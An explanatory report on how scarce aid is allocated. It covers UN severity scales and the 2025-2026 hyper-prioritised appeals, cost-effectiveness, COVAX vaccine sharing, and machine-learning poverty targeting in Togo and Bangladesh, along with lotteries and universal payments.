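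Famine is the most severe classification for an area. Under IPC (2025), at least 20 per cent of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children under five must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day.

Under the 20 per cent rule, some households may be worse off than their area's phase suggests, as *Integrated Phase Classification*, a guide from the American famine early-warning network FEWS NET, points out. Suppose that 18 per cent of the people in a district of 500,000 are in the emergency phase, and 22 per cent in a district of 100,000. The map would show an emergency only in the smaller district, although it has 22,000 people in that phase and the larger one has 90,000. Planners can avoid overlooking the larger district by also using the IPC's estimates of how many people are in each phase.

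Hungry people often lack clean water, shelter or a doctor as well. A second scale, the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework (JIAF), combines these needs. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), which coordinates UN agencies and charities, endorsed the framework. Its *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023) bases overall severity on outcomes that count as harm anywhere: death, acute malnutrition, epidemics, the loss of people's means of coping, and human rights violations. Severity runs from 1 to 5, where 4 is extreme and 5 is catastrophic. According to the manual, no algorithm or statistical model could do this analysis reliably on its own, so experts from different organisations meet to agree on the ratings.

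The manual counts people as "in need" if a crisis threatens or disrupts their safety, rights, dignity or livelihood, and they cannot restore normal living conditions in time without extra help. Specialists in food, water, health and other sectors each make their own count. To avoid counting the same person several times, analysts take the highest sector figure in each small area and add up the areas, as Global Protection Cluster (2023) explains. With invented figures for two districts, the method works like this:

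| | Short of food | Short of safe water | Without health care | Counted as in need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 40,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Second district | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Both | 90,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 110,000 |

This gives the smallest total that fits the sector figures, because it assumes that everyone in the first district who lacks food or health care also lacks water. If the hungry people there had safe water, at least 100,000 people in that district alone would be in need.

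### From a count to a budget in Sudan

Planners then choose a smaller number of people to target, considering how severe the needs are, whom other organisations will help, and which places aid workers can reach. They estimate the plan's cost either by adding up the costs of the projects that agencies propose or by multiplying the number of people targeted by a standard cost for each service. For example, a ration costing 12 dollars per person each month would cost 14.4 million dollars a year for 100,000 people.

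In its 2025 plan for Sudan, the UN counted 30.4 million people in need and requested about 4.2 billion dollars to help nearly 21 million of them. For 2026, it requested 2.9 billion dollars to help 20 million, according to Cebu Daily News' *UN launches aid appeal for 2026 in a world ‘numbed by distraction’* (2025). The amount requested per person fell from about 200 dollars a year to 145, or about 40 cents a day, to cover food, water, medicine, shelter and protection.

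The budget per person fell by 28 per cent, and cheaper delivery can explain only part of that. OCHA's *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* (2025) estimates that local groups in Sudan deliver aid about 12 per cent more efficiently. The rest of the fall probably means that each person gets less help.

Donors also rarely pay for a whole plan. If they funded 28 per cent of Sudan's plan, agencies could give each of the 20 million people about 11 cents' worth of help a day, or give 5.6 million people the full package and the others nothing. OCHA's *Under fire and under pressure* reports that only 3.5 million of the 10 million people in Sudan with severe or extreme food shortages received regular monthly food aid in 2025.

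### The cuts of 2025

In December 2024, the UN asked for 47.4 billion dollars to help 189.5 million people in 2025. Weeks later the United States, which had supplied 45 per cent of the funding for the 2024 appeal, suspended most of its aid. Its contribution fell from 11 billion dollars to 2.5 billion, and OCHA reports that France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom also gave less.

In March 2025, the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, told its teams in every country to cut their plans. According to OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025), the teams started with the people and places at severity 4 and 5 and put life-saving activities first, including protection from violence. Each team could adapt these criteria to local conditions. Plans for refugees and migrants, who often live among better-off populations, instead sorted activities into three tiers: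 food, water, shelter and emergency health care first, education and livelihoods second, and long-term integration third.

OCHA called the result hyper-prioritisation. Fletcher, the UN relief chief, described it as a "triage of human survival", according to UN News' *Brutal cuts mean brutal choices warns UN relief chief, launching ‘survival appeal’* (2025). By June, the number of people in the ordinary plans had already fallen to 178.7 million, and the new core covered 114.4 million.

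| Appeal | People in need | People targeted | People in the core | Sum sought | Sum received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, at launch | 305 million | 189.5 million | No core | $47.4 billion | – |
| 2025, from June | 298.9 million | 178.7 million | 114.4 million | $44 billion, including $29.1 billion for the core | About $12 billion by December |
| 2026 | 239 million | 135 million | 87 million | $33 billion, including $23 billion for the core | $5 billion by March |

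Even the reduced appeal fell far short of its target. *The great aid recession* (Jassem, 2025) reports that donors met 28 per cent of the UN's humanitarian funding needs for 2025, the lowest share on record. Agencies gave at least some help to 98 million people, 25 million fewer than in 2024.

### The 2026 appeal and the plans for 2027

In 2026 the UN made the core permanent. It promoted the appeal as a plan to save 87 million lives, which overstates what aid does. Even if all 87 million people faced the famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people a day, about 6.4 million would die in a year. The 87 million is therefore the number of people agencies hope to help, and there is no published estimate of how many deaths their aid would prevent.

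Reports of progress need similar care. In March 2026, *На кампанию ООН «87 миллионов жизней» выделят $23 миллиарда* (2026), an article from the Kyrgyz news site 24.kg, reported that pledges had brought the total to 8.7 billion dollars. It also reported Fletcher's claim that agencies had helped more than 7 million people in January and would reach 87 million if they kept up that pace. This would be true only if they helped different people each month, but a family that is starving in January usually needs food in February too.

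OCHA normally launches its overview in early December. By 4 December 2026 the 2027 edition had not appeared, but two large agencies had published their own plans. The World Food Programme (WFP) wants 12.15 billion dollars to help 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, according to its article on allAfrica (2026). It counts 266 million people in acute hunger. About 39 million of them are in the emergency phase or worse, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). WFP intends to put the most severe hunger first, but it has set aside 24 per cent of its budget to help communities withstand future shocks and 4 per cent to address the root causes of hunger.

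The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has asked for less money each year since 2024. The figures below come from Arab News (2026), except for the latest pledges, which come from The Rio Times' *UN Refugee Agency Seeks US$7.1 Billion* (2026).

| Year | Sum sought | Sum received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 49% |
| 2025 | $10.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 36% |
| 2026 | $8.5 billion | $2.9 billion by late November | 34% |
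| 2027 | $7.1 billion | $1.6 billion pledged by 1 December 2026 | 22% |

The 22 per cent was a record for pledging day, partly because UNHCR had asked for less money. The 3.8 billion dollars it received in 2025 covered 36 per cent of that year's appeal, but the same amount would cover 53 per cent of the 2027 appeal.

### Whether needs were redefined to fit the money

The case for ranking needs openly is strong. When donors fund barely a quarter of an appeal, agencies have to cut the rest, and without a shared ranking each will cut whatever is easiest. Fletcher argues in the foreword to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) that the plan sets out what agencies should do and what they should do first if the money runs short. OCHA also cites impartiality, the humanitarian principle of helping the people in most urgent distress first.

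Damian Lilly, a consultant who has worked for the UN, and Mike Pearson, an analyst at ODI Global, accept the need to prioritise but criticise how the UN has done it. They note on allAfrica (2026) that the UN's count of people in need fell from 339 million in 2023 to 239 million in 2026, although by most measures conditions had worsened. They attribute part of the fall to new methods of counting and part to political pressure to keep the figures down. Planners drew tighter geographical limits and began to count only needs that arise from shocks such as wars, floods and epidemics, so a family that is hungry because of long-term poverty can drop out of the count while still hungry.

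Lilly and Pearson also say that planners often base targets on how much money they expect, even though targets are supposed to reflect severity. Planners hope donors will be more generous towards a modest request. But in countries from Chad to Somalia, changing the sum requested had little effect on what donors gave. If that is right, asking for less hides needs without bringing in more money.

The claim that needs are rising is hard to check. UNHCR counted 117.8 million displaced people at the end of 2025, down from 123.2 million a year earlier. The number of people in acute hunger also fell, from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025, but ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025* (2025) attributes this mainly to analysts covering fewer countries and having less data. The critics have a stronger case about the definition, because restricting the count to shocks changes who qualifies,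 whether hunger is rising or falling, and makes the figures for 2023 and 2026 unsuitable for comparison.

They say that agencies targeted 75 per cent of people in need in 2015 and only 38 per cent in 2026, but the 2026 figure is doubtful. By OCHA's figures, the 2026 plans target 56 per cent, while the core covers 36 per cent. The share has fallen by either measure, but the size of the decline depends on which target is used. This supports their proposal that the UN publish a single target and count needs separately from what it can afford.

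OCHA has acknowledged the gap. In his foreword to OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025), Fletcher wrote that asking for less money did not mean there were fewer needs. Publishing separate numbers for people in need, people targeted and people in the core is more honest than publishing only the last. But headline writers and donors tend to focus on the 87 million.

### The rule that the UN follows in effect

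Hyper-prioritisation comes closest to strict priority with a threshold, because it puts severity 4 and 5 ahead of milder needs. It also ranks kinds of need, with food and emergency health care before schooling. In the earlier example of a 12-million-dollar fund, the food for Sudan and the clinics in Somalia would probably qualify for the core, while the year of school in Malawi would not.

The practice differs from strict priority. Severity ratings apply to areas, so a fairly secure family in a devastated district may get help before a starving one in a calmer district. Agencies also spread their supplies thinly, which resembles equal shares more than serving the neediest in full. In the Central African Republic, more than half of the people who received help got only a third of what the plan had promised.

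Costs play little part in the ranking. For 2026, the UN asked for 4.1 billion dollars to help 3 million people in the Palestinian territories. That is about 1,370 dollars per person, more than nine times the figure for Sudan. The plans cover different services at different prices, so the gap does not prove that either is wasteful. But the severity criteria do not require comparing these costs, as a rule that took conversion rates into account would.

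The IASC manual makes severity results comparable between countries but warns against using them to prioritise one crisis over another. Hyper-prioritisation applies a single severity line inside each country and does not rank crises directly. However, a country with many people at severity 4 and 5 gets a larger part of the core appeal, so the ratings still influence how the world divides its aid. This gives governments and agencies a reason to argue for higher ratings.

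### Healthy years of life per dollar

Health economists usually start from costs. They measure what each treatment adds in healthy years of life and fund the treatments that gain the most per dollar. One common unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one healthy year lost:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with a condition × disability weight

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose blindness has a weight of 0.2. An operation that prevents 30 years of blindness then gains six healthy years, while saving a child who goes on to live another 60 years in good health gains 60. If the operation costs $100 and saving the child costs $4,500, the cost per healthy year is about $17 for the operation and $75 for saving the child. A fund that followed this rule would pay for every available operation before paying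 to save any children.

The weights come from human judgement. Joshua Salomon and colleagues asked about 30,000 people, in five countries and online, which of two people with different conditions was healthier. The answers, published in 2012, agreed closely across most of the surveys, but less so in Bangladesh. This is some of the best evidence that people in different cultures can agree on how bad a health problem is. However, respondents judged who was healthier, not who should receive treatment first or how illness compares with a lost education.

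In 1990, as part of a plan to extend public health insurance to more poor residents, Oregon officials ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, largely by cost-effectiveness. Capping a tooth ranked slightly above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman within hours, because capping was so much cheaper. After an outcry, the state rebuilt the list by hand and gave more weight to saving lives. The first list was a real example of the headaches problem, because many small gains added together outranked a fatal need.

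Disabled people also object that a simple count of healthy years can rank them below able-bodied patients with the same illness, because each year of life a treatment gives someone with a lasting disability counts as less than a full year. The US government rejected Oregon's revised plan in 1992, saying it could discriminate against disabled people. Counting every year of life saved as a full year removes this fault, but a treatment that saves someone's life and also cures their disability then gets no credit for the cure.

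Cost-effectiveness and the UN's severity scale can favour opposite uses of the same money. If a food convoy to a besieged town would cost 4 million dollars and prevent 200 deaths, while the same sum spent on vaccines in a peaceful country would prevent 1,000, the severity scale would favour the convoy and the healthy-years rule would favour the vaccines. A fund that considered only severity would prevent 800 fewer deaths and might not notice. A fund that considered only cost-effectiveness would rarely help besieged people, which would reward whoever made them expensive to reach. Weighted priority takes both into account, and the Oregon list suggests that the public will not accept a scheme that ignores severity.

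### Sharing vaccines by population or by need

COVAX was the most ambitious attempt so far to allocate one scarce good to the whole world. The vaccine alliance Gavi, the research funder CEPI and the World Health Organization (WHO) set it up in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly and share them fairly. Each participating country was to receive doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 per cent of its people. WHO would consider how badly the disease threatened each country only after that.

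Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues objected in the journal *Science* in September 2020 that treating countries identically is unfair when their needs differ. Their Fair Priority Model has three phases:

1. Prevent early deaths and other irreversible harm, by sending doses where they save the most years of life.
2. Reduce poverty and economic damage.
3. Stop the virus from spreading, starting with the countries where transmission is highest.

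For the first phase, they measured years of life lost against one standard life expectancy for everyone, so a death at 40 counted equally in Chad and Japan. The invented figures below compare the two rules for a million doses.

| | Country A | Country B | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 30 million | – |
| Years saved per 1,000 doses | 15 | 3 | – |
| Doses shared by population | 250,000 | 750,000 | 6,000 |
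| Doses under the Fair Priority Model | 1,000,000 | 0 | 15,000 |

The Fair Priority Model saves two and a half times as many years if the forecast is right. If the epidemic moved from A to B before the doses arrived and the two rates swapped, sharing by population would save 12,000 years and the Fair Priority Model only 3,000. Waves of Covid did move this quickly, and many poor countries could not count their deaths reliably. Population shares were also simple enough for governments to accept before anyone knew which countries would be hit hardest. The criticism of population shares is stronger for the later stages of the pandemic, when information had improved and some countries had already vaccinated most of the people at risk.

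Under COVAX's equal allocation rule, wealthy countries that had paid into it were entitled to their share even if they had bought plenty of vaccine elsewhere. In June 2021 the United Kingdom received about half a million doses from COVAX, roughly twice as many as it sent to all of Africa that month, according to the Associated Press. In October 2021, COVAX finally reserved a month's supply for countries with few other sources.

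Neither formula determined who was vaccinated first. Rich governments had signed contracts directly with manufacturers, often for several times the doses they needed. COVAX relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India restricted exports in the spring of 2021 during its own outbreak. COVAX had aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had shipped about half of that by mid-January 2022. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than seven in ten in rich countries.

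COVAX closed at the end of 2023, after delivering nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories. It supplied most of the vaccine that the poorest countries received, and Gavi credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. But most of its doses came after the worst of the shortage. A better allocation formula would have changed little, because COVAX could divide only the doses that richer buyers had left.

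### Earmarks, thresholds and the people below the line

Donors can override an aid ranking by earmarking money, which means giving it only for a particular country or purpose. Suppose donors give $100 million, and a ranking assigns $70 million to Sudan and $30 million to a second country. If donors earmark $20 million for the second country, the UN can still achieve the planned split with the unearmarked $80 million. If they earmark $50 million for the second country, Sudan can receive at most $50 million, whatever its severity rating.

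The United States pledged 2 billion dollars to UN-run funds in December 2025 for a list of 17 countries. The list omitted Afghanistan, where about 1 million people were due to receive food aid in the lean season of 2025, down from 5.6 million a year before. WFP has asked donors for money that it can send wherever needs are greatest. Some vaccine donors also chose the recipient countries themselves, and many donated doses arrived so close to their expiry date that poor countries rejected more than 100 million of them in December 2021 alone.

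Several groups share the power to set the threshold. UN agencies, charities and donor governments, including the United States and Britain, jointly designed the severity scale. Fletcher chose the two criteria for the 2025 cuts, and country teams applied them. The people affected had much less influence. OCHA wanted to avoid rushed consultations, so planners relied mainly on what communities, including more than 1,100 people in Yemen, had told them for the original plans. Those people had described their priorities, but nobody had asked them who should lose aid if most of the money disappeared. Power over the threshold is also shared in English health care. NICE, which assesses treatments, long accepted most of those that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per healthy year gained, until the government agreed in December 2025 to raise that range as part of a trade deal with the United States.

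The 2026 core leaves out 152 million people in need. Agencies hope to help 48 million of them if enough money arrives, but no target includes the other 104 million. Lilly and Pearson count up to 11 country plans that the UN dropped or began to phase out in 2026, with no assurance that development agencies would take over. OCHA says it wants orderly exits but admits that aid workers may have to leave some places where considerable needs remain. A group of 89 aid organisations warned in ReliefWeb's *Collective NGO Statement on Release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* (2025) that ranking by severity had reached its limits.

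Milder needs become more severe when nobody meets them. OCHA estimated that the cuts could push 13.7 million people from the crisis phase of hunger into the emergency phase. By mid-2025, agencies had reached only 16 per cent of the farmers and herders they had planned to support. Some of those left out would then need food aid, which costs more than seeds or animal feed. WFP claims that a dollar spent before a disaster can save up to seven, though it has an interest in saying so and concedes that returns vary. Even a much smaller return would justify spending something on people just below the line, but under strict priority they get nothing until the needs of everyone above it are met.

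The cuts also reduced the data that would show whether these people's conditions were worsening. In Yemen, the system that tracks displaced people stopped in March 2025, and elsewhere agencies collected less data on hunger and malnutrition. Without a survey, a district cannot be classified as severity 4, even if hunger there is that severe.

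## Using machine prediction to find the people most in need

An agency that has chosen a district still has to work out which families in it are short of food or money, and it can rarely afford to visit them all. Some governments and charities therefore estimate each household's poverty from data that already exist. The procedure has four steps:

1. Surveyors question a sample of households about what they own or consume.
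2. Analysts match the answers to other data about the same households, such as phone records, and train a model to predict the answers from those data.
3. They use the model to score everyone else, including people whom nobody surveyed.
4. The agency pays the people whose scores fall below a cut-off, which it usually sets to fit its budget.

*Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes the same steps for satellite images, which analysts use to estimate wealth in places without surveys. An older version, the proxy means test, uses a short interview. Households report things an official can check, such as their roof material, and a formula estimates their consumption from the answers.

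All these methods make two kinds of mistake. The exclusion error is the share of eligible people whom the programme misses, and the inclusion error is the share of recipients who were not eligible. Gonzales Martinez and Cooray (2025), in *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning*, give the formulas:

exclusion error = eligible people missed / all eligible people

inclusion error = ineligible people paid / all people paid

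If a programme pays exactly as many people as are eligible, each ineligible recipient takes the place of an eligible person, so the number of ineligible people paid equals the number of eligible people missed.

Exclusion error, the share of poor households a programme misses, is hard to interpret without knowing what the error would be if households were chosen at random. In Indonesia, Gonzales Martinez and Cooray cut it from 28 to 20 per cent by training separate models for groups of similar neighbouring regions. But they counted the poorest 40 per cent of households as poor, and paying 40 per cent of households at random would miss only 60 per cent of the poor. Reaching the poorest 20 per cent is harder, since paying 20 per cent of households at random would miss 80 per cent of them.

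### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's government launched Novissi, a cash aid programme, in April 2020, when Covid-19 lockdowns had stopped many people from working. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, did not cover wealth. It first paid informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom it identified by the occupations listed in the voter register. About 510,000 people received roughly $10 every two weeks.

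The government then extended the programme to poor rural areas with the charity GiveDirectly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the system they developed for this in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They used satellite-based estimates of wealth to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They also trained a model to predict wealth, using a phone survey of 8,915 people and hundreds of measures of their phone use, including night-time calls, mobile money and the places they called from. The budget covered 29 per cent of the people who registered, so the programme paid those with the lowest predicted wealth.

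The researchers compared this method with the alternatives by simulating each one on the people in their survey. The last column of the table applies their results to 1,000 phone users, of whom the poorest 290 are eligible.

| Method in the 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error | Eligible people found, out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 136 |
| Paying the poorest occupations | 59% | 119 |
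| Paying the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 113 |
| Paying the poorest cantons | 67% | 96 |
| Paying people who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 93 |
| Choosing at random | 71% | 84 |
| Novissi's original list of informal occupations | 78% | 64 |

The phone model finds 52 more eligible people than chance does, but it still misses 154 of the 290, and the money goes to 154 other people instead. The original occupation rule suited its first purpose, which was to help city workers who had lost their income. It does worse than chance because many of the poorest people in the countryside are farmers.

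When Aiken and colleagues simulated a nationwide programme, the phone model had less of an advantage. Its exclusion error, the share of poor people it missed, was 50 per cent, compared with 52 to 55 per cent for paying the poorest areas and 48 per cent for paying farm workers. A proxy means test would have missed only 37 per cent, but Togo would have needed a recent register of every household to use one.

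The rural figures have an important weakness because the phone survey did not measure consumption. People were counted as poor if they had a low score on a proxy means test, which explained about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption nationally. The model could therefore predict this score well and still miss people who consumed very little.

The simulation also covers only phone users. In rural areas, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. People could also miss out at registration, before the model scored them. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded. Combined with the model's errors, these shares imply that only about 14 in 100 eligible poor people would have been paid, assuming the shares were the same for poor people and independent of the errors. The true share may differ because the obstacles overlap,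 but better prediction alone could not have removed them.

This gap limits the researchers' fairness check. They found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men, and that targeting by area treated ethnic groups less evenly than the model did. But they could check only households with phone records, so the result doesn't cover women who could not register because they had no phone.

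Predictions also go out of date. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the advantage over targeting by area. A programme that keeps using phone records therefore has to keep paying for new surveys.

### Phone records, surveys and neighbours in Bangladesh

Villagers may know who is poor without any model. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested this in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly was giving 22,000 households about 300 dollars each. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households in detail and checked how well each method identified the poorest 21 per cent. For the community method, 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood met to rank its households from poorest to richest.

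| Method | Share of the poorest found | Cost of each extra household screened | Share of the possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | $1.25 | 58.5% |
| Phone records | 32% | About zero | 45.1% |
| Community meetings | 26% | $2.33 | 38.8% |
| Choosing at random | 21% | – | 32.6% |

The last column compares each method with a perfect one that costs nothing, giving more weight to dollars that go to poorer households. The proxy means test scores highest, even though the cost of the interviews would have reduced each payment from $236 to $229. It may do less well in practice, because the researchers fitted their formula more carefully than most governments do.

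In Togo, phone records came out slightly ahead on the same calculation, by 68.1 to 65.7 per cent. Interviews there cost about 4 dollars per household, and the programme had to screen twice as many households on a similar budget. The Togo data also left out people without phone records, which made the phone method look better than it was.

The choice therefore depends largely on the budget per household screened. If each interview cost 4 dollars, phone records were better for budgets below 15 dollars per household in Bangladesh and below 51 dollars in Togo. The researchers estimate that phone records would be the best method for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. They would often be the best method for a fund trying to find a small number of recipients in a large population, provided that phone companies shared their records and most poor people had phones.

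Combining methods has produced mixed results. In Bangladesh, adding phone records or community rankings to the proxy means test did not make it more accurate. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) summarises an Afghan study that found a benefit. The study measured how often each method would rank a very poor household as poorer than another household, where guessing would be right half the time. Phone records were right 68 per cent of the time, a survey of assets 73 per cent, and phone records and survey data together 78 per cent.

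### When more capacity beats better prediction

An agency with money to spare could improve its model or serve more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these options for an agency that uses predictions to decide whom to check more closely. The agency can check a share α of the population and wants to find the worst-off share β. The quality of its predictions is R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that they explain. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves, the share of the worst-off that the agency finds is

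V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a cut-off on a bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person falls below both cut-offs, one for predicted and one for actual outcomes, when the correlation between the two is √R². Dividing by β gives the share of the worst-off whose predicted outcomes also fall below the cut-off.

Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off 20 per cent of people, can check 20 per cent of the population, and uses predictions with an R² of 0.25. It would find about 44 per cent of the worst-off. Checking 40 per cent of the population would raise that to 69 per cent, while improving R² to 0.45 and still checking 20 per cent would raise it to only 54 per cent.

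The prediction-access ratio is the gain from more capacity divided by the gain from better prediction. Here it is about 25 percentage points divided by 11, or roughly 2.4, so the agency should expand its capacity unless this would cost more than 2.4 times as much as improving the model. Better prediction is most valuable when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can check about as many people as it wants to find. Most real programmes fall between these extremes.

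The researchers tested their conclusions on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15 per cent of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people were out of work. An office that checked the 10 per cent of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28 per cent of those at risk. It would have to check about 40 per cent of jobseekers to find 75 per cent of those at risk. A much simpler model, which fits on one sheet of paper, found between 1 and 8 per cent fewer of the people at risk. An office could reasonably accept this loss in exchange for a rule that caseworkers can understand and explain.

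These results rest on the assumption that checking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for a caseworker interview but not for a cash payment, since money paid to the wrong person cannot go to anyone else. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) therefore include costs in a simulation of cash payments in Ethiopia. Interviewing a household costs 13 dollars and paying it costs 100 dollars, both adjusted for local prices. In a typical programme, officials have data on 20 per cent of households and make payments to 5 per cent.

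If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this programme already divides its money well between interviews and payments. To give more weight to gains for poorer households, the researchers used a standard formula in which the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of a household's consumption, so a dollar for someone living on 1 dollar a day counts 27 times as much as a dollar for someone living on 3. Under this formula, the programme should spend more on interviews and pay fewer households. The agency therefore has to choose its allocation rule before its analysts can work out how much data to buy.

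Improving predictions also delays aid. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that waiting for more accurate predictions can do more harm than good if inequality is high or the budget is large. An agency that can help nearly everyone gains little from a more precise ranking, and people go without help while it collects the data.

### When targeting by area is enough

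An agency can sometimes reach more poor people by paying everyone in one village than by ranking individuals. Suppose it has 500 payments for two villages of 500 people each, and 500 of the 1,000 villagers are poor. If it used a model to predict who is poor, 350 of the payments would go to poor people. If 450 of the poor live in the first village, paying everyone there reaches all 450 and requires no personal data. If only 275 of them live there, using the model is better.

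*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) reports on a mathematical model by Ali Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals works better than targeting areas only when inequality between areas is low and the budget is high. The budget matters partly because a small one can go entirely to the poorest area, while a larger one also has to cover places where poor and richer people live side by side.

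The field evidence broadly fits the point about inequality. Across the whole of Togo, where areas differ a great deal, targeting by area did almost as well as targeting by phone records, but it did much worse within the 100 poorest cantons. In the small part of Bangladesh that Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues studied, targeting by area found 24 per cent of the poorest households, barely more than chance. Results vary in other services too. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite research in which Wisconsin schools could get much of the benefit of an early-warning system without predicting each pupil's risk. They also cite a study of eviction prevention in which contacting individuals worked much better than contacting whole neighbourhoods.

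It makes sense for a global fund to choose areas first, because countries and regions differ so much in poverty. Predictions about individuals become more useful inside a chosen area, where it is harder to tell from an address how poor a family is. But the fund would still need a way to help very poor people in richer areas, who would otherwise get nothing.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

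A cut-off can give help to one person and deny it to another with a nearly identical score, even when the difference is smaller than the model's usual error. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that agencies should often use lotteries instead. The philosopher John Broome had proposed weighted lotteries because he thought a person with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. The paper applies his idea to machine learning, where an agency can only estimate how strong each person's claim is.

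In the simplest weighted lottery, each person's chance in a draw equals the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all claims still in the draw. Suppose three people have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are two payments. In the first draw, their chances are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The agency then removes the winner, recalculates the chances and draws again. Over both draws, the three people have about an 84, 68 and 49 per cent chance of being paid, whereas a cut-off would always leave the third person with nothing.

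Chance also protects people from repeated mistakes. If four agencies use the same model and the same cut-off, someone whom the model wrongly scores as well off will be turned down by all four. If each agency instead gave that person an independent one-in-three chance of help, all four would turn them down about 20 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues add that several models can be equally accurate overall yet disagree about particular people, so whether someone gets help may depend on which model the agency happened to choose.

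But a lottery sometimes passes over a person with a very strong claim. In the example, the neediest person receives nothing 16 per cent of the time, which would be hard to defend if the agency were giving food to starving people. It is better to pay those who are clearly among the neediest on the evidence, and to hold a lottery only among people whose scores are too close to the cut-off for the model to separate them. This keeps most of the benefit of prediction, and the agency could learn where its model goes wrong by following up both winners and losers.

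### Automated targeting that failed people

Targeting has a poor record even without machine learning. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues cite a 2004 review in which a quarter of poverty-targeted programmes in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites a later review of 42 programmes in 25 countries, all of which missed at least 44 per cent of the people they were meant to reach. Novissi's errors therefore look less unusual when compared with those of other programmes.

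Jordan's cash programme shows how a formula can go wrong through its choice of indicators. The programme, which the World Bank helped to finance, ranks families using 57 indicators. In 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that several of these were poor guides to hardship. Heavy use of electricity or water could make a family look better off, although poor families may have inefficient appliances. Owning a car could have the same effect, although some families needed one to carry water and could barely afford the fuel. Jordan's National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, and the World Bank defended the ranking as a way to direct limited money to the poorest. Limited money is a good reason to rank families, but the complaint is that these indicators rank them badly. The operators could address that complaint by publishing the indicators' weights and comparing families' scores with what they lack.

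In the Indian state of Telangana, officials linked records from different government databases to find people who no longer qualified for subsidised food. Journalists reported in 2024 that a rickshaw driver's family had lost its ration card because the system confused him with a car owner who had a similar name. The state said it was removing ineligible cardholders, but in 2022 India's Supreme Court had ordered it to recheck cards it had cancelled. The error in the driver's case came from matching records, so a better model of poverty would not have prevented it.

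Nowak proposes that software should only place people in a queue for human review and never reject anyone. This would prevent a wrong match from ending a family's rations automatically. But when money runs out before a reviewer reaches the end of the queue, the people still waiting lose their aid, just as if the software had rejected them. His system has been trained only on data about invented people, so it provides no evidence about how real reviewers would use such a queue.

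### Paying everyone instead

Human Rights Watch and other critics of targeting favour universal benefits, which go to everyone or to everyone in a broad group, such as children. Nobody then misses out because of a low score, and the agency does not have to collect phone records or assess families by the appliances they own. People can still miss out if they do not register or have no way to receive the money.

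The main drawback is that the same budget must cover more people. Suppose an agency has $29,000 for 1,000 people and wants to help the poorest 290. With Novissi's error rate, the two approaches compare as follows.

| | Pay 290 people chosen by the model | Pay everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per recipient | $100 | $29 |
| Poor people who receive something | 136 | 290 |
| Poor people who receive nothing | 154 | 0 |
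| Total that reaches the poor | $13,600 | $8,410 |

The model directs 62 per cent more money to the poor than paying everyone would, but leaves more than half of them with nothing. Whether targeting is better depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful to a person as they get more of it. Under the cube formula from the Ethiopian study, and counting only gains to the poor, targeting does more good if each poor person lives on 400 dollars a year. Paying everyone does more good if each lives on 100 dollars, because even 29 dollars makes a large difference to someone that poor.

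In a simulation for Togo, Aiken and colleagues divided 4 million dollars equally among 154,238 people, which came to about 26 dollars each. Every targeting method they tested did more good than this equal split, as long as planners chose the right number of recipients. The result supports targeting when the budget is small, but it also depends on assumptions about the value of money and leaves out harms such as resentment between neighbours or the loss of privacy.

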